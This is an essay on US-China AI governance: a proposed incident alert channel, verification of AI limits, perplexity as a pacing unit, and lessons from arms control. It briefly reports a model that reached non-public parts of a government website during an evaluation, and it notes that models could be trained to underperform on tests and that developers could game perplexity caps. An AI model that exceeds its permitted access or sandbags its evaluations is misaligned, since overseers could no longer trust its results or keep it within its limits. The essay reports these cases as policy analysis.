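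Some arrangements are useful even if they don't provide an instant answer. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, American and Chinese officers meet to review dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The meetings help them discuss conduct over the long term, but were no help in the first hours after the 2001 collision. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024.

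A UN directory of cyber contact points tells governments whom to call. It opened in May 2024, and more than 100 governments have named diplomatic or technical contacts. The UN secretariat sends test messages to check whether they answer. Governments decide whether to use the directory and what to disclose. In 2021, a UN expert group on cyber security recommended that a state should be able to acknowledge a warning without accepting that its contents are true. A channel for AI incidents could adopt the same rule.

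### The AI incident channel of September 2026

At a meeting with He Lifeng in New York on September 20, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media reported only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI".

Six days later both governments had a text. The two versions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* commit them to "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The agreed text omits the proposal's stated purpose, to notify, and its rough threshold, national security, so a government could comply by setting up a channel and never using it.

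Bessent again stated some of the purpose in his speech of November 10. He said the two sides expected to establish a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the speech. *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that he gave no start date. Xinhua's report of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, nine days after the speech, does not mention the channel.

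Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. OpenAI disclosed a useful test case this autumn. EconoTimes reported that one of the company's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, and that the company found no evidence that anyone's personal records had been exposed. It is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing about a case like this, in which an American model gained access to a foreign government's website but China was not affected and the damage was slight.

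A low threshold would cover many such cases and keep the line in use, but each government would regularly have to describe its companies' failures to a rival. A high threshold would avoid that, but the line might not carry a real message until an emergency.

Bessent's phrase "its models" would also limit a rule to each side's own models, leaving out those from third countries. Ruhl imagined China learning that a model from a third country's laboratory had begun moving money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre where Xiao works, suggests organising the dialogue around three groups of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunctions can produce a discrete event that somebody could report. Systemic risks, such as gradual dependence on AI, mostly cannot, so they belong in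 the talks rather than on the line.

Military accidents might be handled through yet another channel. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an American drone swarm malfunctioned in the South China Sea, an officer would have to choose between the military line and the AI one, and no public text explains which to use.

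It is also unclear who will staff the channel. Trade officials ran the September talks, and neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry is an obvious place for a desk that takes technical messages overnight. The governments have not said what should happen after an alert. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without a shared idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

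American politics may limit how much the two countries share through the channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September announcement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He might see a duty to report incidents as the start of such a drift, and might object for the same reason to Ruhl's proposal that the two countries also notify each other of planned events, such as major training runs. Ruhl took the idea from a 1971 US-Soviet agreement that covered both nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. But Washington and Beijing would find notice of training runs much harder to accept, because it would reveal what AI system the other country will soon have, while a launch notice mostly reveals where a missile will come down.

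### The design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Outside experts have supplied many of the missing details. In the July draft, Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Neither the Australian episode nor a model's gradual loss of reliability would meet that definition.

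Their channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts about dangers that both governments share, such as theft by third parties and loss of control. It would leave accusations against states to other channels. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the US-Russian cyber arrangement to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, the kind of message they want to exclude. They also want officials to use the channel regularly between emergencies.

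Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The State Department already hosts the American end of the nuclear centres, where one of its officials is director and a senior military officer is deputy. An AI centre could similarly have a diplomat as director and a CAISI official as deputy. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that runs security assessments of AI models before release. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think military ones are more likely to break off contact in a political dispute.

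The draft also divides the channel's traffic into three tiers, using distinctions from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), the Forum's slides for a government workshop in May, treats information sharing as continuous and running in every direction. Incident reporting is a formal notice that a company typically sends to an authority within a set time, and incident response means containing the damage as it happens. Elmgren and Koh change "reporting" to "notification" because "reporting" sounds like regulation.

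By September the proposal had grown. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue in which the two sides would agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and domestic rules, notify each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, which would include company representatives. They model the dialogue on the 1998 maritime agreement, whereas the July draft had looked mainly to hotlines and the nuclear centres.

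The September version also brings in the armed forces. Its cybersecurity subgroups cover both military and non-military matters, and existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones. Including the armed forces makes sense because the accidents most likely to look like attacks are military ones, but it fits poorly with the July argument for civilian agencies. Separate subgroups might let one government suspend the military part and keep the rest, although when China broke off military talks in August 2022, it also suspended talks on climate change and several kinds of crime.

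The maritime agreement is a poor model for speed, but a good one for reviewing incidents and for recovering from a breakdown, since the officers resumed meeting after one. If the two governments adopt the September plan, they would do well to set up the notification procedure first, without waiting for the subgroups to agree on a full set of definitions.

### An example: a criminal group steals a model

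Suppose an American developer discovers that a criminal group has copied the weights of a frontier model, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and remove the developer's safeguards. Elmgren and Koh list such a theft among the events their channel is for.

The first message could follow the pattern of Johnson's message about the *Liberty*: what happened, what we are doing, and what you should not take it for. An invented version might read:

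> Subject: theft of AI model weights. Sent 14:00 GMT. An American developer discovered today that an outside group had copied the weights of one of its frontier models within the past four days. We believe the group is criminal and acts for money. We do not know where the copy is and are looking for it. The model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and hospitals, banks and power companies in any country could be targets. We know of no attacks so far. We are warning software companies. We are not accusing any government. Please confirm receipt. We will send an update by 20:00 GMT, and a technical contact is available now.

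The Americans would not describe the security hole the thieves used, because others could use it, or explain how they know the group is criminal, because that might expose an informant. They would also withhold the test results, except for the one line about software flaws. China would also withhold information. If its police were already watching the group, or if somebody had offered the file to a Chinese company, a full answer would reveal what the authorities can see on their own networks.

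Washington has a reason to hesitate before warning Beijing that a copy of a leading American model is loose, because Chinese intelligence might try to get it. Officials who think they can recover the file within a few hours will be tempted to wait. Once the copy has spread, waiting gains them little, because Beijing will probably hear of it anyway, and it deprives Chinese banks and hospitals of time they need to prepare.

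Even a careful message can be misread. Chinese officials may suspect that Washington is preparing to blame "criminals" when the model attacks a Chinese bank the following week. If American investigators then search foreign servers for the copy, the search may look like an intrusion. American officials, in turn, may take Beijing's silence for guilt when the duty officer is only waiting for instructions. Beijing could reduce that last risk by simply acknowledging receipt.

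The sentence about a criminal group is also a problem for the IAPS design. The channel is not meant for saying who was responsible, but the sender has to say something about the thieves so that the receiver can tell whether the message is a warning about a shared danger or an accusation. In the first hours, the Americans may not know who the thieves are. If they suspect hackers working for the Chinese state, they will probably not use the channel, and Beijing could learn to draw conclusions from their silence. The sender could write "thieves unknown" and leave the question for later, which is honest and would probably be easier for Beijing to accept.

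A second message might include a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A hosting company could use it to recognise an exact copy without learning how the model works. But the thieves can avoid a match by altering the file slightly, and a buyer could use the hash to check that a copy is genuine.

### Secrets, companies and suspension

Many officials will object that exchanging information about AI gives away too much. Evaluation results show how capable a model is and where it is weak, and a rival can use both. This objection is stronger against routine exchanges of results than against warnings, since the sample message needed only one sentence about what the model could do.

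One option is for the United States and China to share their testing methods but keep the results private. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that they begin with how to test models for extreme risks. It notes that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own evaluations, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found their results similar to his company's. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, would also start with non-sensitive technical information. But Beijing may doubt that this would be an exchange between equals. In May Bessent said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI rules and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

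Companies are a harder problem, because they usually learn of an incident before any government does. A developer that has just lost control of its model weights will call its lawyers and try to work out what happened. It may also tell its government less if it thinks that Beijing will hear about it the same day. The September IAPS plan would bring company representatives into the subgroups, which would help with definitions but would not make anyone report an incident. Washington could promise to remove company names and to consult the developer before sending a notice, but it would still depend on the developer's goodwill unless US law required prompt reporting to the government.

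The NIST workshop slides warn against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. A government that passes on a company's first guess may start the panic the channel is meant to prevent. The usual answer is to send a short notice early, mark what is unconfirmed, and correct it in later messages. Governments also need to be able to act on an alert, for instance by reaching their own hospitals, and the slides caution that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond.

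One side might also suspend the channel during a quarrel. Elmgren and Koh accept that Beijing may try to extract concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They think the best safeguard is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, so that neither sees the channel as a favour to the other. They find some signs of this. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and the Mythos model alarmed Chinese experts too.

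That is encouraging, but relations are already under strain. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported after the Shenzhen summit that analysts expected the new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test the truce. Freeman and McFarland would not rely on any official crisis line with China. They recommend adding quieter contacts that neither government would bother to cancel, such as low-profile meetings between designated officials, a non-political coordinator in Washington and unofficial exchanges. During the 1950s and 1960s, American and Chinese diplomats held regular talks even though their governments did not recognise each other. These may have been little more than shouting matches, but Freeman and McFarland write that the talks are credited with lowering the risk of war at several points.

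Regular use would make a suspension easier to notice and show whether the equipment works. Operators on the Washington-Moscow hotline tested it every hour, often by sending passages of literature. The two AI desks could do the same from the first day, before their governments have agreed on what an incident is.

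## Deciding what to limit and how to check it

A warning line doesn't limit what either country builds. If the two countries want to agree on mutual limits, they first need a unit that both can count, so that each government can compare what each side would give up before it signs and check afterwards whether the other is complying. The choice of unit also determines what the agreement leaves unrestricted, and engineers tend to focus their work there.

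### What SALT I counted

In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. The United States kept 1,054 launchers on land and could have up to 710 at sea. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 on land and could have up to 950 at sea.

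Launchers were a convenient unit because satellites could photograph them. Silos don't move, and missile submarines spend years in shipyards that the other side can watch. Neither country had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them.

But the number of launchers was a poor guide to how much damage a country could do. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The agreement did not limit these, and satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. Each government had proposed a ban in 1970 on terms that suited itself. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow would not accept, and the Soviet proposal allowed flight tests to continue, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up.

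The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in 1973 and soon deployed them. Over the 1970s, the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number roughly tripled, while the number of launchers changed little. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so American officials began to worry that they could destroy American silos in a first strike. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

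The choice of unit was not the only cause, since the Pentagon wanted the new missiles and neither side had offered a ban that the other could accept. Later agreements moved in stages toward counting actual warheads, and the checks had to become more intrusive as they did. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted a missile as carrying multiple warheads if any missile of its type had ever flown with them. In two Soviet missile fields, the launchers for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles looked alike, and Moscow agreed to count them all as multiple. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was possible only because inspectors could examine the missiles.

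### Candidate units for AI

| Unit | What the parties would count | When they would know | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Operations used to train a model | Before or during training | Better algorithms |
| Chips and data centres | Computing capacity at each site | At any time | What the owners use it for |
| Tested capabilities | Results on agreed tests | After training | Abilities the tests miss |
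| Conduct | Events such as a release | When the event happens | Use inside the company |
| Perplexity | Errors in predicting text | During or after the first stage of training | Later stages of training |

The most common proposal is to limit training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP). Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have extra duties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that limiting computation is appealing because outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, governments can control who buys the chips, and operations can be counted. But no regulator yet counts them independently, and Ansari finds that governments rely on the figures developers report.

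A limit on computing operations does not restrict improvements in algorithms, much as SALT I did not restrict the number of warheads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today.

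Governments could also limit the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI agreements, notes that a compute threshold can be a total or a speed, in operations per second. A limit on speed is in effect a limit on chips, which are AI's closest equivalent to missile silos. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 leading chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

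Limiting the number of chips has two drawbacks. The same chips that train new models also run existing ones for hospitals and banks, so a limit would restrict both uses. The two countries also start from unequal positions. If Chinese chipmakers are as far behind as Bessent says, an equal ceiling would mostly restrict the United States, while a freeze would preserve its lead. The governments could therefore agree to count chips and still find it hard to agree on a limit.

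Limits on tested capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, come closest to addressing what governments fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits this way but reject the approach because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it exists. By the time testers find a dangerous ability, thieves can already steal the model. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the agreed tests.

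Public conduct is easier to observe. Beijing can see when an American company releases a model and could tell whether it had waited 20 days, but it cannot see what the company does with the model beforehand. This matters because, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the most advanced model in figures OpenAI published in November is an internal one, well ahead of anything the company sells.

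Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting a different quantity, the share of a company's computing capacity used to make models more capable. An independent auditor would verify the company's figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its capacity this way, and they estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. A share is harder to check than a total because the auditor has to judge what each project is for.

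### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as another unit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and Pachocki wants developers to use it to compare their models. He suggests that they commit to common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders argued more broadly for limiting how far AI may outstrip people.

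A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose the next three tokens turn out to be ones to which it had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. For a text of *N* tokens, with *pᵢ* the probability that the model gave to the *i*th actual token:

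perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A lower score means better prediction. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

Perplexity improves when a developer uses more computation or finds a better algorithm for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore covers some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. But it doesn't measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward the model for successful answers and actions.

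The later stage can add a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) finds that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same holds for closed models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

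On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems. A limit would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes in summarising the reply, has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the delay to look for better training methods.

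Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies could game the measure. A crude way would be to build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a company had changed how it divides text into tokens for a good reason or to worsen its score. Larsen and colleagues also expect unused discoveries to pile up under a cap, where anyone who broke the cap or stole the discoveries could use them. They still support limiting perplexity alongside other limits, with a third party judging compliance.

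Pachocki's proposal is for companies. Governments using it as a unit would face a further problem, because American and Chinese officials could not check it equally well. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so American officials could measure perplexity on those models, as Ivanov did. Chinese officials would have to trust figures from American companies or ask for access to those companies' most valuable models. Pachocki acknowledges that even publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

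### A worked proposal: the draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. They believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that a halt might have to last for decades. They admit that no government is currently willing to sign such a text. The draft is still useful to negotiators because it gives specific numbers and pairs them with checks.

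| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban's threshold is lower than the amount of computation developers had already used to train some models. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the threshold by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels and required navies to scrap ships.

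Nobody outside a building can count the operations inside it, so the draft adds a limit on hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic rate, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the level that requires approval, but training a banned model would be impractical.

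Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared computations. Before a run that needs approval, they would see all the training code and data and check that the run would use only techniques on an approved list. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

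Algorithmic improvements would weaken these thresholds every year. The draft therefore lets its technical body lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, which seems the hardest part to check because research can't be measured in units. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, because they think at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Interviews will become less informative as AI systems do more of the research.

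Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as a precedent for a numerical cap. The treaty also shows the risk of capping a quantity that the other side can only estimate. American officials inferred the size of Soviet tests from tremors and argued for years about whether some had exceeded the limit. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the tests.

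### When inspection costs too much

The draft would let Chinese inspectors read the training code of an American company. That might catch cheating, but the code is one of the things the company and its government most want to protect.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals keep paying for arms races both would rather avoid because it is hard to make monitoring both effective and safe. Monitoring has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but the same information can help a rival attack or overtake the state that admits the inspectors. If every check that is effective enough is also too dangerous, the two states will not agree, even if both are sincere.

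Take two identical states with invented numbers. Mutual restraint saves each of them 10 points. A state that cheats and escapes notice gains 8 points compared with complying, and one that is caught loses 10. They can choose from three checks:

| Check | Chance of catching a cheat | Average result of cheating | Cost of exposed secrets | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | +4.4 | 1 | None, since both expect cheating |
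| Less intrusive check | 60% | −2.8 | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Full inspection | 90% | −8.2 | 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

Full inspection easily deters cheating, but neither state will accept it because it exposes secrets worth 12 points to protect savings worth 10. Satellites expose almost nothing, but they would probably miss a cheat. The less intrusive check makes a deal possible where these two options alone would not. It catches cheats less often than full inspection does, but often enough to deter them, because in this example a state expects to lose by cheating if the chance of being caught is above about 44%.

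A deal can also become possible if the states come to fear the race more. If restraint saved 15 points and the other numbers stayed the same, each side would be 3 points better off even with full inspection.

Coe and Vaynman apply their argument to the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that weapons inspectors would help his enemies find him, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on his security forces. In the Cold War, once both superpowers had satellites, each could already see the other's silos, so an agreement to count them exposed almost nothing new.

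The two sides of an AI agreement would have different secrets to protect. The country with the better training methods has more to lose from an inspection, and may demand something in return for admitting inspectors. A country that expects to learn a lot from inspecting its rival may push for thorough checks partly for that reason.

### Less intrusive checks, and how ready they are

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows what a good check looks like. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the missile base. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent, because no physical measurement can show whether a model is dangerous, and tools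 for examining its inner workings do not yet give results that experts everywhere would accept.

Checking what chips are doing is more realistic. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 possible hardware mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement. The mechanisms most needed for treaties were the least mature.

Officials could use some of the simpler methods now. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large cluster. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but the owners were not trying to evade detection. Ansari found no systematic tests against deliberate evasion and no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

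Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering questions with a finished model requires much less. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow connections could allow existing services to run while preventing large training runs. An inspector can examine a cable without reading anybody's code, so this is a promising candidate for the six-point check in the example. But the method depends on the algorithms of 2025, and researchers are working on ways to train models across weak connections. It also works less well for limiting reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

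*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another method, which is to record fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster so that inspectors can check the operator's account against them. The two sides do not need a processor that both trust, which would suit the United States and China because each would suspect a monitoring chip made by the other. The method cannot detect chips that the owner has never declared.

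The most precise option is a meter in the chip that counts operations and reports only the total. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could do part of this, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's basic software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, and think technicians could add devices to existing chips within a year or two, once inspectors know where the chips are. As of 2026, most of the methods that reveal the least to a rival still need more research, and the methods that are ready are the easiest to cheat.

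Ansari would not require these devices to be impossible to break into. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on seals and cameras that reveal tampering, and the same standard could work for chips. That standard would not solve the problem of hidden sites. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme in other buildings, some of them at the same site.

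### What history says about checks

Many arms-control agreements have no formal checks. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021, drawn from an Uppsala University database, by their level of oversight. The highest level allowed someone other than the state itself to confirm compliance. The next level relied only on states' reports about themselves, and the one below that merely provided for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight at all. States signed 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

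Wan and colleagues' analysis came out of a two-day workshop, and its categories are loose. For example, they name SALT among the agreements that built up independent inspection, although SALT had no inspectors. Their count also does not show whether agreements with checks worked better than those without. Still, governments clearly do often sign limits they cannot verify. Wan and colleagues conclude that the most durable checks came from periods when rivals had much to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it, which is close to what Coe and Vaynman's argument would predict.

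Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth find in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that states are more likely to give up a weapon if it seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. For a limit to hold, states also need a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, a way to see whether others comply, and a small enough number of countries whose agreement matters. Clear lines have worked better than complicated rules. In the Second World War the main European powers kept poison gas off the battlefield, but rules that allowed submarines while restricting how they attacked merchant ships soon collapsed.

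By these standards, a broad limit on AI looks difficult because AI has great military and commercial value and many of its uses are harmless. It helps that so few countries can build frontier models. A narrow rule, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, is clear, but other countries can barely check compliance. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states look for things they can observe, such as the physical features of AI-enabled weapons, how those weapons behave, and the computing hardware behind them.

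Biological weapons show how a ban can fail when a dangerous technology is hard to count and easy to confuse with legitimate work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from holding biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It sets no numerical limit, because a few cells can grow into a large stock, and it provides no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of workers.

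Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the 200-page draft. American officials said it would not catch cheats, who could hide a small laboratory or clean one up before a visit, and that it would endanger defence secrets and drug companies' confidential information. In terms of the example above, they thought the protocol carried the risks of full inspection but had only the detection rate of satellites.

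Supporters replied that the visits would at least have deterred some cheating, and suspected that the United States was protecting its own laboratories. Weeks later *The New York Times* revealed secret American research on defences against germ weapons that included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The American rejection ended the negotiation, although other countries had also tried to weaken the protocol. Wan and colleagues blame "major powers", not just the United States, for blocking it.

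*Governing dual-use technologies* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares the Biological Weapons Convention with the IAEA, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the nuclear arms reduction treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification and a way to update its rules as the technology changes. The comparison cannot prove that inspectors would have saved the convention, because chemical weapons plants and missiles are also easier to find than germs.

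### Limiting something that can be copied

AI weights are more like germs than missiles because they are easy to reproduce and hide. A technician can copy a model in minutes and hide it on a few disks, so a ban on owning more than ten copies would be pointless. Once a developer publishes the weights, no government can recall them. Scher and colleagues therefore put their main limit on training, before a model exists. For models that are already public, they try to prevent only large amounts of further training.

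Some of the missile experience carries over, because copies of a model need hardware to run. A person with a stolen frontier model and one server can do some harm, but running the model as a workforce of thousands of agents takes a data centre. Two governments could therefore count large data centres much as they once counted silos, and leave small ones alone. They would have to lower the size limit as algorithms improved, until it covered equipment owned by ordinary companies and eventually by households. Scher and colleagues fear this will happen if research continues. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and do not think anyone should.

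Because models can be copied, states could also get around a training limit in a way that had no equivalent in SALT. A state could keep every promise about its own training runs and steal a better model from abroad, or buy a stolen one. The victim would struggle to prove the theft, and a register of chips would show nothing unusual. If Washington and Beijing ever limit training, each will also want the other to protect existing models. Neither can easily check the other's security without learning how to breach it.

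## Trading concessions and answering restraint with restraint

A government that limits its own AI will usually want something in return. A reciprocal concession is something one side gives up on the condition, or in the expectation, that the other will give something too. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he wanted a relationship with China "on the basis of balance and reciprocity", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

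Two governments can trade concessions within a single subject, for example by splitting the difference between two numbers. They can also trade across subjects, which diplomats call issue linkage. Or one government can restrain itself first, without any deal, and invite the other to follow.

### Haggling over inspections, 1962–63

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten, and in April 1963 they and the British came down to seven. Khrushchev often said more than three would amount to spying, and Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections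 they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Neither number followed from the science. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimated that unexplained tremors would prompt perhaps 100 requests for inspection a year. If inspectors had picked among 100 tremors at random, seven visits would have given them a 7% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and three visits a 3% chance. In practice they would have picked the most suspicious tremors, and seismology was improving, but either quota would have let them inspect only a sample.

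Fisher and Ury use this episode in *Getting to Yes* to warn against bargaining over positions. They criticize the two sides for fighting over the number of inspections without settling whether an inspection meant one person for a day or a hundred people for a month. This is a little unfair to the Western governments, whose April memorandum did outline procedures. But by then the two sides were using the number to judge who was giving way.

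That month the American and British ambassadors in Moscow reportedly tried another compromise, a total of about 30 inspections over seven years (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). That failed too, and on July 15 Khrushchev withdrew even his own offer of two or three. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point" (State Department, *Editorial Note*). He and his British colleague offered instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where no inspectors were necessary. The three governments signed that treaty on August 5.

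The negotiators succeeded by dropping the part they could not agree on, but the omission did considerable harm. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

AI negotiators could easily repeat the quarrel over inspections. A government might accept twenty visits from inspectors who read electricity meters but refuse even one from inspectors who read training code. If the two sides first agree on what inspectors may see, they can trade the number of visits against how much each visit reveals.

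### Chips for safety commitments

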